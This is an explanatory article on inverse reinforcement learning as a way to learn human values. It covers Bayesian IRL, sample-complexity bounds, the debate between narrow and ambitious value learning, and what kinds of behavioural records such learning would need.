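# Learning Human Values from Data: How Much Inverse Reinforcement Learning Would Need, and of What Kind

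## What it means to infer values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent wants from a record of its behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it a formal treatment. Most work since then has used IRL to teach machines tasks, such as driving a car or flying a model helicopter, from an expert's example. Russell and others have also proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values, since nobody has managed to write those values down but people's everyday behaviour more or less follows them. The proposal raises the practical question of how much human behaviour a machine would have to observe, and of what kind.

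### The problem and its vocabulary

A woman has a free hour at lunch. A *state* is a situation she can be in: at her desk, in the cafe or in the park. An *action* is something she can do there, such as walking left towards the cafe or right towards the park. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Walking left from her desk might take her to a cafe table 95 times in 100 and back to her desk the other 5, when the cafe is full. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how much she wants it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action she takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Mathematicians call this setup a Markov decision process.

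Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function, and works out a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, as *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes it, the learner has all of these inputs except the reward function. It instead has *demonstrations*, recorded sequences of states and the actions a person took in them, and looks for the reward function that would have produced them. That search needs an assumption about how people get from wants to actions, called the *model of the human*.

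Ng and Russell took the simplest one, that the agent always does what is best for it. Jordan Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, explains the test they derived. For an agent that takes action a₁ in every state, a reward function R fits the behaviour exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The inequality therefore holds when, in every state, no switch to another action would raise that total. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for any behaviour, because all actions are then equally good. To choose among the reward functions that pass, Ng and Russell used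 rules of thumb. They favoured reward functions under which the best action beats the next best by a wide margin, and small rewards over large ones.

### Noise, and Bayes' rule

A model of a perfect agent breaks at the first slip. If the woman prefers the cafe and always does what is best, one lunch in the park has probability zero, and the learner must conclude that she does not prefer the cafe after all. Most researchers therefore assume *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but never certain:

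P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b)).

Q(s, a) is the reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and from whatever follows. The sum runs over all the actions b open to her. The noise parameter β sets how closely she follows her own interest. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best action. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists this model among the three most common in the literature, with perfect optimality and causal entropy maximisation. Causal entropy maximisation models the person's behaviour as being as random as the demonstrations permit, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation of IRL. Skalse and Abate add that the real link between what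 people want and what they do is far more complex than any of the three models.

With a formula for the probability of each action, the learner can use Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed combining prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability for every candidate reward function:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

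P(R) is the probability the learner gave to R before seeing any demonstrations, and each later factor comes from the noisy-rationality formula. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions. This is useful for asking how much data is needed, because the distribution narrows as demonstrations come in, whereas a single best guess doesn't show how little data it is based on. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same case for the Bayesian approach whenever the demonstrations are finite. The approach takes a lot of computation. To score one candidate R, the learner must first work out how a person with that reward would behave, which is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, so most methods approximate.

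### How many lunches

Suppose the learner considers only two reward functions and initially considers them equally likely. Under the first, the woman values the cafe one unit above the park, and under the second, she is indifferent. Suppose also that β is 1 and that she always reaches the place she chooses to walk to. She then picks the cafe with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%, under the first reward function and 50% under the second.

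Each lunch in the cafe then multiplies the odds in favour of the preference by 0.73/0.5, or 1.46. Each lunch in the park multiplies them by 0.27/0.5, or 0.54. In natural logarithms, whose unit of evidence is the *nat*, a cafe lunch adds 0.38 and a park lunch takes away 0.62. If she does have the preference, the average lunch yields

0.73 × 0.38 − 0.27 × 0.62 ≈ 0.11 nats.

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the learner can expect to need about 27 lunches.

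That figure is an average, and individual runs vary widely. Twenty cafe lunches out of 27 give odds of 26 to 1, while nineteen give less than 10 to 1, and a little under half of all runs of 27 lunches would end at nineteen or fewer. Weak preferences also take far more lunches to detect than strong ones. If she values the cafe only a tenth of a unit above the park, she picks it 52.5% of the time, and reaching the same odds takes about 2,400 lunches. The example also makes inference easier by supplying β. Choices alone determine only the product of β and the difference in value, so a mild preference in a careful person can lead to the same choices as a strong preference in a careless one.

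### Enough for what?

"Enough data" can mean three different things, and people who disagree about the amount often have different ones in mind.

The least demanding goal is to copy behaviour. A machine that only has to reproduce the woman's lunches needs to know how often she goes to each place, and about 300 lunches would be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. Skalse and Abate point out that the preferences inferred for imitation need not be her real ones. Rohin Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, says that looking for a reward may still let a machine imitate from fewer examples and generalise a little beyond them. A commenter on his post gave another reason. Suppose a person does one thing half the time and another thing the other half, and the machine can predict the details of only the first. A machine that only copies will attempt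 the second action half the time and get it wrong. A machine that has inferred a reward can always choose the first, since the person would not keep doing it unless it were worth something.

Recovering the reward function is a different aim from copying behaviour. In the lunch example it takes no more data, but only because the example supplies the correct formula and the value of β. With those given, the same 300 lunches are enough to estimate the difference in value to within about a quarter of a unit. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if he were offered a treatment that always worked, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour very well across a great many imagined circumstances, but it may be false. A learner can therefore have all the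 data it needs to predict Bob and still be wrong about what he wants.

The most demanding aim is to act well in situations nobody has observed. The main appeal of the reward function is that it could carry over to such situations. Ng and Russell called it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy copied from a driver of the 1930s is of little use to a self-driving car, but much of what that driver wanted (to arrive, and to hit nobody) still applies. The reward transfers only if the learner has found the right one, in the right terms. Suppose the cafe shuts for good and a library opens next door. Whether the woman would like the library depends on whether she went to the cafe for the coffee, the quiet or the warmth. Observing another thousand lunches split between the same cafe and the same park would not show which, so the learner needs different observations.

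Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate this point with food and then prove a version of it. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. In their formal model, people compare pairs of very short sequences of events, judging them partly by the immediate reward and partly by what they expect to follow. The learner wrongly assumes that they judge only by the immediate reward. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore treats means as ends, learning a reward function that equals, up to a constant, the person's estimate of the good still to come.

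They then work through a world of three states: a common state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate step worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount M, after which the agent has to spend a long time back in the common state. Although the learner has unlimited data and fits it very well, a machine that maximises the learned reward goes to the intermediate step and stays there forever. It earns −1 at every moment, the worst possible average in this world. The theorem covers only this small world, and the researchers leave a general version to later work.

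### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much a learner must know also depends on its task. In his essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on the site Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew the distinction that most later writers use. In *narrow value learning*, a machine learns what a person wants from the current task. It learns, for instance, that she wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, or that she wants to fix one bug without introducing others. In *ambitious value learning*, a machine learns what she wants over the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. If humanity disappeared, such a machine could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted.

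The ambitious version must also cover matters on which people are unsure and answer simple questions inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. Christiano doubts that there is a single fact about "what I want" in many of these cases. The ambitious version must cover unfamiliar subjects too, including technologies that do not exist yet and the question of which creatures matter. Shah adds that in truly new situations people have not yet developed the standards by which they would judge. There is then no behaviour from which to infer those standards.

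In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah observes that imitation can at best match human performance, while an ambitious learner should find out what people care about and pursue it more capably than they can. To do that, it must know which of their actions were mistakes. For the sake of argument, Shah assumes the learner has unlimited data, because we can place a person in any simulated world, with false memories of the life that led there, and watch what she does. A reader objected that someone with different memories becomes a different person with different values, so the extra data would describe somebody else. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now and keeping her real memories. He conceded that if new experiences do make new people with new values, the search for one true set of values fails and more data would not help.

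Most IRL research is narrow in this sense, by Shah's account, and whether narrow learning is enough is in dispute. Christiano accepts the main argument against it, which is that sufficiently capable machines will make plans no human would think of, and someone will need a standard for judging those plans. But he thinks narrow learning can achieve more than it first seems. A machine could learn robust intermediate aims, such as keeping its user in effective control of it, and could keep collecting data and asking questions as circumstances change. If he is right, the machine would not need all its data before acting, but it would always need more. An ambitious learner that had to get everything right in advance would need far more data at the start, and perhaps no amount would be enough.

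### Where the question came from

According to the Future of Life Institute's page *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, one aim of one of his projects is to address the theoretical question of whether an AI could ever learn all of human values from flawed human choices. In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans wrote that IRL appeals to people partly because data for it seems so plentiful, since any record of human behaviour might serve and Facebook's logs alone held trillions of data points. They argued that most of this data would be very hard to use, because a video or a history book is not divided into states and actions, and a log of clicks covers only what people do at a screen.

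Five years later, Jan Wehner asked which properties data must have if IRL is to learn human values from it. His LessWrong post, *Data for IRL* (2022), came out of a summer research programme in Switzerland. He called the question "widely neglected" and named Steinhardt and Evans as the one exception. That is fair if he meant the kinds of human data needed, but less fair to the theorists who have long worked out how many demonstrations IRL needs in small artificial problems. One reader suggested that the question is neglected because IRL is still so far from modelling people well that most researchers work on the model and leave the data for later.

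There are five views on this question. Theorists of sample complexity, the study of how many observations a learner needs, hold that the amount of data needed can be calculated once somebody has specified the situations, the model of the human and the accuracy required. Wehner, like Steinhardt and Evans, thinks the records of behaviour must run longer and cover more varied parts of life than the data now easy to collect. Others would rather ask people than only watch them, for example by having them judge which of two outcomes is better. A more recent view is that language models have already learned most of the necessary information about human values from text. Some think it is too early to gather data, because nobody can say which data would help until somebody has defined what the machine is supposed to learn.

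## The view that the amount can be calculated

Theorists of sample complexity start with a given world and model of the human, and choose a tolerable error ε and a tolerable chance δ of exceeding it. A formula then gives a number of observations that is always enough to meet this target. Theorists call a learner that meets it *probably approximately correct* (PAC). An upper bound is a number of observations with which some known method succeeds, and a lower bound is a number below which every method fails on at least one problem of that size. When the two bounds are close, we know roughly how much data that kind of problem requires.

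### Matching features

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved the classic result in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They assume that a person's reward depends on a list of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state, such as how quiet a place is or how good its coffee is. Each feature has a score from 0 to 1, and

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

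Here φᵢ(s) is the score of feature i in state s, d is the number of features, and the weight wᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i. The learner knows the features but not the weights, whose sizes add up to at most 1.

A policy's total reward is then the same weighted sum of the quiet, coffee and so on that it collects over time, with later amounts discounted. If a machine collects nearly the same amounts as the woman at lunch, it earns nearly the same reward by her standards, whatever her weights are, so it can match her without learning them. Abbeel and Ng's method searches for weights under which she outscores every policy found so far, works out the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to a list. It repeats this until no choice of weights puts her more than ε ahead of every policy on the list. Some mixture of the listed policies then does as well as she does, to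 within ε.

The learner needs people only for estimating d averages, and the number of demonstrations m that suffices is

m ≥ 2d/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2d/δ),

where γ is the discount factor. The number of states does not appear. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure, about 12,000 demonstrations guarantee a result within 1 unit of the person's, on a scale where nobody could earn more than 10. The figure is the same for ten states and for ten million.

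A tighter analysis, which Umar Syed and Robert Schapire used in 2007, removes the factor d in front. Since the weights add up to at most 1, the error in the total cannot exceed the error in the worst single feature. The requirement falls to about 1,200 demonstrations for ten features and only about 2,600 for ten thousand. This is the best evidence the optimists have, because it means a much richer description of what people care about requires little extra data. In practice, even less data can be enough. Abbeel and Ng's learner learned each of several driving styles in a simulator from about two minutes of driving.

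However, feature matching only helps the machine do as well as the person in the world where she gave the demonstrations, because it does not require the machine to find the right weights.

### Recovering the reward

A harder goal is to find a reward function under which the person's own policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed was the first formal guarantee for this goal. They start from Ng and Russell's test, but their learner must estimate the transition probabilities from data, and small errors in those estimates can reverse the test's result.

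Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case in which a small error in an estimated probability reverses the inferred preference. In terms of the lunch example, suppose one door leads to the cafe 50.1% of the time and another leads there 50% of the time, and both otherwise lead to the park. The woman always takes the first door. If her reward depends only on where she ends up, a learner with the right probabilities concludes that she likes the cafe at least as much as the park, while a learner that estimates 49.9% for the first door concludes the reverse. Telling 50.1% from 50% takes about a million trials of the door.

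Komanduru and Honorio exclude such near-ties by assuming a margin ρ. After scaling the rewards so that their sizes add up to 1, the person's action must beat every alternative by at least ρ in every state. Their learner then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ after m samples, where

m ≥ 64/(αρ²) × [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² × ln(4nk/δ).

Here n is the number of states, k is the number of actions, and α is the smallest chance of reaching any given state in one step from the start. For a fixed margin ρ, the number of samples required grows on the order of n² log(nk). It also grows as 1/ρ², so halving the margin quadruples the data required, and no finite amount is enough if the margin is zero. A small margin can outweigh the other factors. In one simulation with five states and five actions, the margin was 0.0032, so n²/ρ² × ln(nk) alone comes to about 8 million samples. Success rates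 in that simulation approached 100% at around the number the theory predicted, while Ng and Russell's original method did much worse on the same data.

In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) built families of two-action problems that look almost alike but have different correct rewards, so no method can reliably tell them apart after seeing too few steps. With 100 states, their formula implies that a learner that has seen 47 steps or fewer picks the wrong problem at least half the time. The minimum number of steps needed grows on the order of n log n, where n is the number of states.

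The lower bound of n log n and the upper bound of n² log(nk) describe different problems, so they can't be combined into a range for the true requirement. The construction behind the lower bound needs a margin that shrinks roughly as n to the power −1.5. At that margin the upper bound grows at least as fast as n⁵ log(nk), which leaves a very wide gap between the two bounds.

Metelli and colleagues closed most of the gap for a different target. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so they try to recover the whole set of those that do. Their learner succeeds when every reward function in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most ε in every state, for every action and at every step, and the other way round. For the hardest problem of a given size, the expected number of samples is at least

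(1/1024) × (H³nk/ε²) × (½ ln(1/δ) + n/5).

H is the *horizon*, the number of steps in a demonstration, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the world behaves the same way at every step, H² replaces H³ and the constant becomes 1/512. A simple method that samples every state, action and step equally often needs the same number of samples, up to logarithmic factors. Theorists call such a match a minimax result because it gives the best possible performance on the worst problem.

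The example is a small world of ten places and five actions, with demonstrations of twenty steps, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure. All the results below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Quantity | Samples |
|---|---|
| Proved minimum for the hardest problem | about 200,000 |
| H³nk/ε² × (ln(1/δ) + n), with constants left out | about 600 million |
| Proved to be enough for the simple method | about 50 billion |

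The smallest and largest figures differ by a factor of more than 200,000, even though they match "up to logarithmic factors". Such bounds are a reliable guide to how the requirement grows (doubling the horizon multiplies it by about eight, and halving the error multiplies it by about four) but a poor guide to the number itself. The horizon H also affects performance, because a reward error of ε at each step can cause a loss proportional to Hε.

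### Samples of the world and samples of the person

Nearly all of the 600 million samples are observations of how the world responds to actions. In the setting of Metelli and colleagues, the learner picks a state, an action and a step, and observes where the action leads. It can also ask what the person would do there, but the main theorem assumes the person's policy is already known, as does Komanduru and Honorio's upper bound. A learner that already has a good model of its surroundings therefore needs none of these observations.

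The number of observations needed of the person depends on how the theorist assumes she behaves. If she is perfectly rational and always acts the same way in the same situation, one observation of her in each state at each step is enough. The small world would then require 200 observations, or ten if her choices don't vary from step to step.

Metelli and colleagues also consider a person who picks at random among several equally good actions. The learner then needs to know only whether she ever takes an action, since taking it even once proves that it is among the best. If her rarest choice has a probability of 10%, the learner must observe her 44 times in a single state for a 99% chance of seeing it. Over the whole small world, the proved minimum is about 1,100 observations in the hardest case. The requirement grows without limit as her rarest choice becomes rarer.

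All this still assumes that the person never makes a mistake. A single mistake would count as proof that a bad action was among the best.

### People who make mistakes

Under noisy rationality, a single choice is weak evidence of what a person prefers, so the learner in the lunch example needed about 27 lunches to detect a preference of one unit. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier sample-complexity results for IRL assumed a perfectly rational expert. Their paper, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to noisily rational experts.

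Their learner knows how the world works and knows the person's noise parameter β, so every sample is a sample of the person. It chooses a state and asks her to demonstrate from there, an approach known as *active* IRL. The expected number of queries before the learner has a PAC policy is at most

4hk²(k − 1)³n / [δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²],

where ε is now the tolerable loss in total discounted reward, and h is the learner's initial uncertainty in nats, which is at most ln 3 × nk(k − 1). For a fairly careless person the formula grows as 1/β², so someone half as consistent needs about four times as many queries.

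The proof has three steps. While the learner's policy falls short of the target, it must have a real chance of choosing badly in some state. The person would be expected to behave differently in that state if the learner's choice were right than if it were badly wrong, so watching her there yields at least a certain amount of information on average. Since the learner's initial uncertainty is finite, it can gain that amount only a limited number of times.

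For the small world of ten places and five actions, with β = 1, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerable loss of 1 unit and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives roughly 16 billion queries, more than anyone could answer. But when Bajgar and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 cells, with β = 4 and only two possible starting points, a version of their method that gives more weight to the states the learner expects to visit reached its target within 50 queries. The guarantee therefore shows that a finite number of queries is enough even when the person answering makes mistakes, but it gives almost no indication of how many are needed.

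The simulations also show that the choice of questions matters. An older method selects questions about the states in which the person's next action is hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a grid with a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. Every action in jail is equally good, so behaviour there is always unpredictable, and the older method kept selecting jail and yielded no useful information. Their own method selects the question whose answer would give the most information about the learner's possible mistakes, and it found the best policy within ten queries in all 16 trials. On a grid where every cell was an equally likely starting point, however, an earlier risk-based method did about as well as theirs.

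In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how fast errors shrink when the person is imperfect. They analyse a standard method that models behaviour as partly random and rewards as weighted sums of known features. They measure error as the distance between the distributions of the learner's and the person's trajectories, beyond what the best available reward function would leave. Their error bound shrinks inversely with the number of demonstrations, rather than with its square root as in earlier guarantees for IRL, so a tenfold improvement takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred. The squared error in the weights shrinks equally fast, but this measure counts errors only to the extent that behaviour could reveal them.

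A learner can also draw on several imperfect demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a declared limit on how far she falls short of the best possible behaviour. If a driver is at most slightly worse than the best, the learner can rule out every reward function under which her driving would be terrible. Each additional demonstrator can only narrow the set of reward functions that remain. If the demonstrators vary enough, the learner can recover the reward functions that make the best behaviour optimal, even though nobody has demonstrated that behaviour or come close to it.

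Kim and colleagues show that a new demonstrator is sure to help if her declared shortfall is smaller than the share of her time she spends on situations and actions that nobody has yet shown, divided by the number already shown. If she spends 20% of her time on new ones and the others have shown 50, the shortfall must be below 0.004, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. These theorems treat each demonstrator's habits as fully known, so they concern the number of people, not the number of observations. Someone must also supply the declared limits. An examiner might do this for driving, but it is hard to see who could do it for how well a person lives. A limit that is too strict would rule out the true reward function.

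Prior knowledge about which rewards are possible also reduces the number of examples needed. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees one correct answer to each of many questions, where several answers might be correct. It assumes that the true rule for correctness is on a finite list of candidates. If the demonstrator is always right, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length and in inverse proportion to the learner's error rate. For an error rate of 1%, that is on the order of 1,400 examples with a million candidates and about 2,100 with a billion.

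### Knowing when to stop

Since the formulas overestimate the data needed by so much, a learner in practice needs another way to tell whether it has enough. In the Bayesian approach, the learner draws many reward functions from its current distribution and computes, for each, how much its planned policy would lose compared with the best policy for that reward. It stops asking for data once, say, 95% of those losses fall below a tolerable level. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) uses this idea to build a stopping rule for robots.

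The lunch example shows how much this can reduce the data needed. Suppose the learner starts with three equally likely hypotheses: the woman prefers the cafe by one unit, she is indifferent, or she prefers the park by one unit. If β is 1 and she goes to the cafe three times in a row, the probability that she prefers the park drops to under 4%, so taking her to the cafe is already very unlikely to be the worse choice for her. The learner still gives a 23% probability to her being indifferent. Three lunches can therefore be enough to decide where to take her, but learning what she wants takes far more. Bajgar and colleagues accordingly treat the two as separate objectives, and on their 100-cell grid the best questions for one were not the best for the other.

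Komanduru and Honorio describe a check for a learner without a Bayesian distribution. The learner scales the reward function so that, under the estimated transition probabilities, the person's action beats every alternative by at least one unit in every state. If this takes only modest rewards, small errors in the estimates cannot overturn the result, but if it takes enormous ones, the margin is small and the learner needs more data. The check is useful because nobody knows the margin in advance.

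Both tests take the learner's assumptions as given. A learner can pass them with complete confidence even if its list of reward functions omits the true one or its value for β is wrong.

### 110 million trips

The largest published application of IRL is choosing routes. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Matt Barnes and colleagues trained reward models on about 110 million trips from around the world. Each stretch of road is a state, each turn is an action, and each trip is a demonstration. The largest model had 360 million parameters, about three per trip. This is possible because one trip crosses many stretches of road and so provides evidence about many parameters.

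The resulting routes exactly matched travellers' actual routes 16% more often for cars and 24% more often for two-wheelers than those of the existing method, which combined travel time with hand-set penalties.

The study shows that IRL can use data on this scale, and that travellers' choices contain information about their preferences that engineers had failed to write down. It is much weaker evidence about human values in general. The map already divides the world into states and actions, and the learner receives each traveller's destination as input, so it never has to infer the goal of the trip. Millions of people also face much the same choice. Few of these conditions hold for choosing a career or caring for a parent.

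The measure of success is also agreement with behaviour, which a learner can improve by predicting habits and mistakes. A parameter of the reward function need not describe anything anyone values. In one case from Nottingham, the map wrongly treated a gated road as private, and the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled the error.

### What the formulas take as given

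The main objection to this view is that the formulas assume the hard parts are already done, because they require known features or a known list of states, and a correct model of the human. If the woman goes to the cafe because it is quiet, but the learner's only features are coffee and price, it can match both perfectly and still take her somewhere loud, no matter how many lunches it has observed.

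A defender can argue, with some force, that if going from ten features to ten thousand only about doubles the demonstrations needed, the learner might as well include every feature anyone can think of. But somebody still has to think of each feature and find a way to measure it. A machine that matches ten thousand features of the woman's day must also reproduce a great deal that she doesn't care about, including her mistakes. As the list grows, feature matching comes closer to copying, and the machine has less room to do better than she does.

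The assumed model of the human is harder to defend. Bajgar and colleagues need to know β in advance, and Kim and colleagues need to know how far each person falls short. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for a wrong model, and their fast rate still holds, but it then guarantees only quick progress towards the best fit that model can give. For Steinhardt and Evans's smoker, Bob, the best fit might well be a reward function that values smoking, and a learner with the faster rate would settle on it after fewer observations.

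## The view that longer and more varied records of life are needed

Sample-complexity formulas count observations, each of which is a state together with the action a person took in it. Steinhardt and Evans, and later Jan Wehner in *Data for IRL*, think the main shortage is of records that follow one person for long enough, through enough parts of her life, and with enough detail about her circumstances. People already leave behind an enormous amount of recorded behaviour, but more of the same kind would not make up for this shortage.

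### Turning records into choices

Supervised learning requires people to label many examples for each new task. IRL also requires human work, although it might be able to use any record of behaviour, even a novel about people in imagined situations. Someone has to divide the record into states and actions, and usually has to supply the transition probabilities.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a video of two co-pilots flying a plane. Each frame shows only part of the scene, and the footage often jumps forward in time. The learner has to work out what each pilot is doing, which is difficult when one of them only nudges the controls or nods to the other. It also has to learn what the controls do.

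Suppose someone then attacks one of the pilots, and he hits back by reflex. It is unclear whether the blow is evidence of his values, but any software that labels the actions in the video must treat it as either a choice or an involuntary movement. The learner may infer that the pilot likes to retaliate if the blow is labelled a choice, and may miss evidence that he wants to protect himself if it isn't. Either label assumes a theory of what counts as a choice, and IRL cannot correct that theory afterwards because the learner never observes the mental processes that lead from wants to actions. Better video software would help with the nudge and the nod, but not with the reflex, since two people who agree on exactly what the video shows can still disagree about whether the pilot chose to hit back.

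The learner also needs information about which actions were available to the person. If it wrongly treats an action she didn't take as available, it may infer that she strongly wanted to avoid it. For example, a learner that treats the locked office roof garden as open could infer that the woman at lunch dislikes roof gardens.

Click logs are the easiest records to divide into states and actions, because the state is whatever the screen displays, the action is a click or a scroll, and a computer can store both exactly. But they leave out the many people who can barely use a computer, and they miss a large part of everyone else's life. For example, it is hard to learn from someone's clicks how much they enjoy swimming.

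### The same people or different people

Econometricians distinguish *panel data*, which follow the same people over time, from *repeated cross-sections*, which sample different people each time. Internet services produce short snapshots of very many users, which resemble repeated cross-sections. Long, complete records of one person's life, including time spent offline, are much rarer.

Steinhardt and Evans explain the difference with an election poll. Most campaign polls sample different voters each time. Suppose Hillary Clinton gives a speech and her support rises by 2 percentage points. Perhaps 2% of voters switched to her from Donald Trump, or perhaps 6% switched to her and 4% switched to him, in which case five times as many people changed their minds. Any two numbers that differ by 2 fit the polls equally well, and a bigger sample would only measure the 2-point rise more precisely.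 To find out how many voters switched each way, the pollster has to question the same people before and after the speech.

The same problem arises when a learner observes one lunch for each of a thousand office workers and finds half of them in the cafe and half in the park. The workers may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer the cafe and the other half the park. Observing another million workers once each would not show which, but observing just ten workers twice could. If they are indifferent, each returns to the same place with probability ½, so the chance that all ten do so is about 1 in 1,000. If they have strong preferences, nearly all of them will return.

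Background information about people can partly make up for the lack of panel data, because the learner can then compare people of the same age or occupation. Steinhardt and Evans are unsure whether this would be enough in general.

### The missing exam

Panel data matter most for long-term plans, in which people do things they don't enjoy to get something later. Someone might study every night to pass a test. A learner that observes a different person each evening finds some people studying, some sitting exams and some starting jobs, but the snapshots don't show whether these are stages of one plan that everybody shares or different plans. A learner that observes only the studying may infer that the student enjoys it, and this theory also predicts her behaviour well on almost every day of the record.

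Facebook and Google have records of the same individuals over many years, but only of what they do online. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia. Such a company probably has a record of all this reading, but is much less likely to have one of her taking the final exam, passing the course and getting an internship because of her grade. Her e-mails might allow a learner to guess some of this, but the reading would still be heavily over-represented. A record of the means that omits the ends makes it very easy for a machine to mistake the means for ends, and Marklund and colleagues proved how badly a machine can behave when it does.

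In a note introducing the essay, Rohin Shah points out that short records would not be a problem for a learner that had the person's entire policy, meaning what she would do next in every possible situation. The learner could then piece together her plans from single steps. The difficulty is therefore practical. An experimenter can get such steps in a simulated grid by placing the demonstrator in any cell, but nobody can place a woman halfway through a nursing degree to see what she does next, so the learner has to wait for her to get there.

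### What a good record would contain

Wehner turns these worries into a list of requirements. He supports two of them with small worked examples and experiments on two standard IRL algorithms, and derives the rest from what psychologists and sociologists have found about human values. He calls the conclusions he draws from those findings "armchair reasoning".

Wehner's first experimentally supported requirement is longer records. If a person needs n steps to reach her goal and the learner observes fewer, the goal may lie outside the record. In his example, someone crosses a small world and the record ends partway. The reward could be in any of six states, because the observed steps are part of a best route to each. Observing the same steps a thousand times would not rule out any of the six, but observing the rest of the journey would, and observing a journey from a different starting point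 might.

The record must also include every feature that matters. In Wehner's example, a person walks to one corner of a room to pick up a key, then to another corner to open a chest with it. Only the chest is worth anything to her. If the record contains her position but not whether she has the key, her behaviour looks inconsistent, since she walks away from the chest and then towards it. Maximum entropy IRL, an older relative of the causal entropy method, accounts for this by assigning some reward to points along her path, and fails to learn that she needs the key to open the chest. Recording whether she has the key would remove the inconsistency. The causal entropy method does much better in this case, but Wehner doesn't think it solves the general problem.

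In ordinary life, a qualification, a visa or a friend's trust can work like the key. A learner without information about them will have trouble explaining much sensible behaviour. Still, these experiments used tiny artificial worlds. They show that short records and missing features can lead IRL to wrong conclusions, but not how often this would happen with human data or how long a record would have to be.

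The first armchair requirement is data from many contexts, because people apply and weigh their values differently in different settings. Safety matters both in a discussion of nuclear disarmament and in one about Covid-19 measures, but it means different things in each, and Wehner thinks personal freedom is at stake only in the second. A learner that observed only the first discussion would have little evidence of how people apply their values in the second. Other researchers have built IRL methods that infer which context they are in or arrange contexts in a hierarchy, and if such methods generalise well, the learner might not need data from every setting. Erik, a reader of the post, doubted that context was a crucial obstacle. He thought people's poor planning and limited knowledge were much more serious, and Wehner agreed that those two problems seemed the hardest.

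Observing a person in varied contexts also lets a learner at least consider whether social norms explain her behavior. If Alice acts on a value in one setting and ignores it in another, she may just be following a norm in one of them. Long records can help in a similar way. Wehner imagines a gentle person who takes a drug that makes her violent. A record that starts after she takes it suggests that she wants to hurt people, while a longer record includes the cause of the change.

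Values also change, so the learner needs recent data. As Wehner puts it, we would be unhappy with a powerful AI that followed the values of people in 1522, and people in the future may feel the same about ours. The need for recent data conflicts with the need for long records. A ten-year record of someone's life may be enough to reveal her plans, but its early years may reflect wants she no longer has. The learner would need a way to tell a change of values from a new stage in an old plan, and the two can look very similar from behaviour alone.

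Finally, the learner needs to observe many kinds of people. A machine that has learned only from Silicon Valley programmers will serve an Indian farmer badly, and vice versa. Wehner also gives a simplified proof that as a learner observes more people, the actions it judges best for everyone come closer to those that really are best. This depends on whom it observes, since a million more programmers would not teach it much about farmers.

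### What people share

A learner could not realistically meet all of these requirements separately for each person. Wehner points out that it doesn't need to, because people share many values. Nearly everyone objects to hurting others needlessly, for example, so a machine can learn this once and use it as a starting assumption for each new person.

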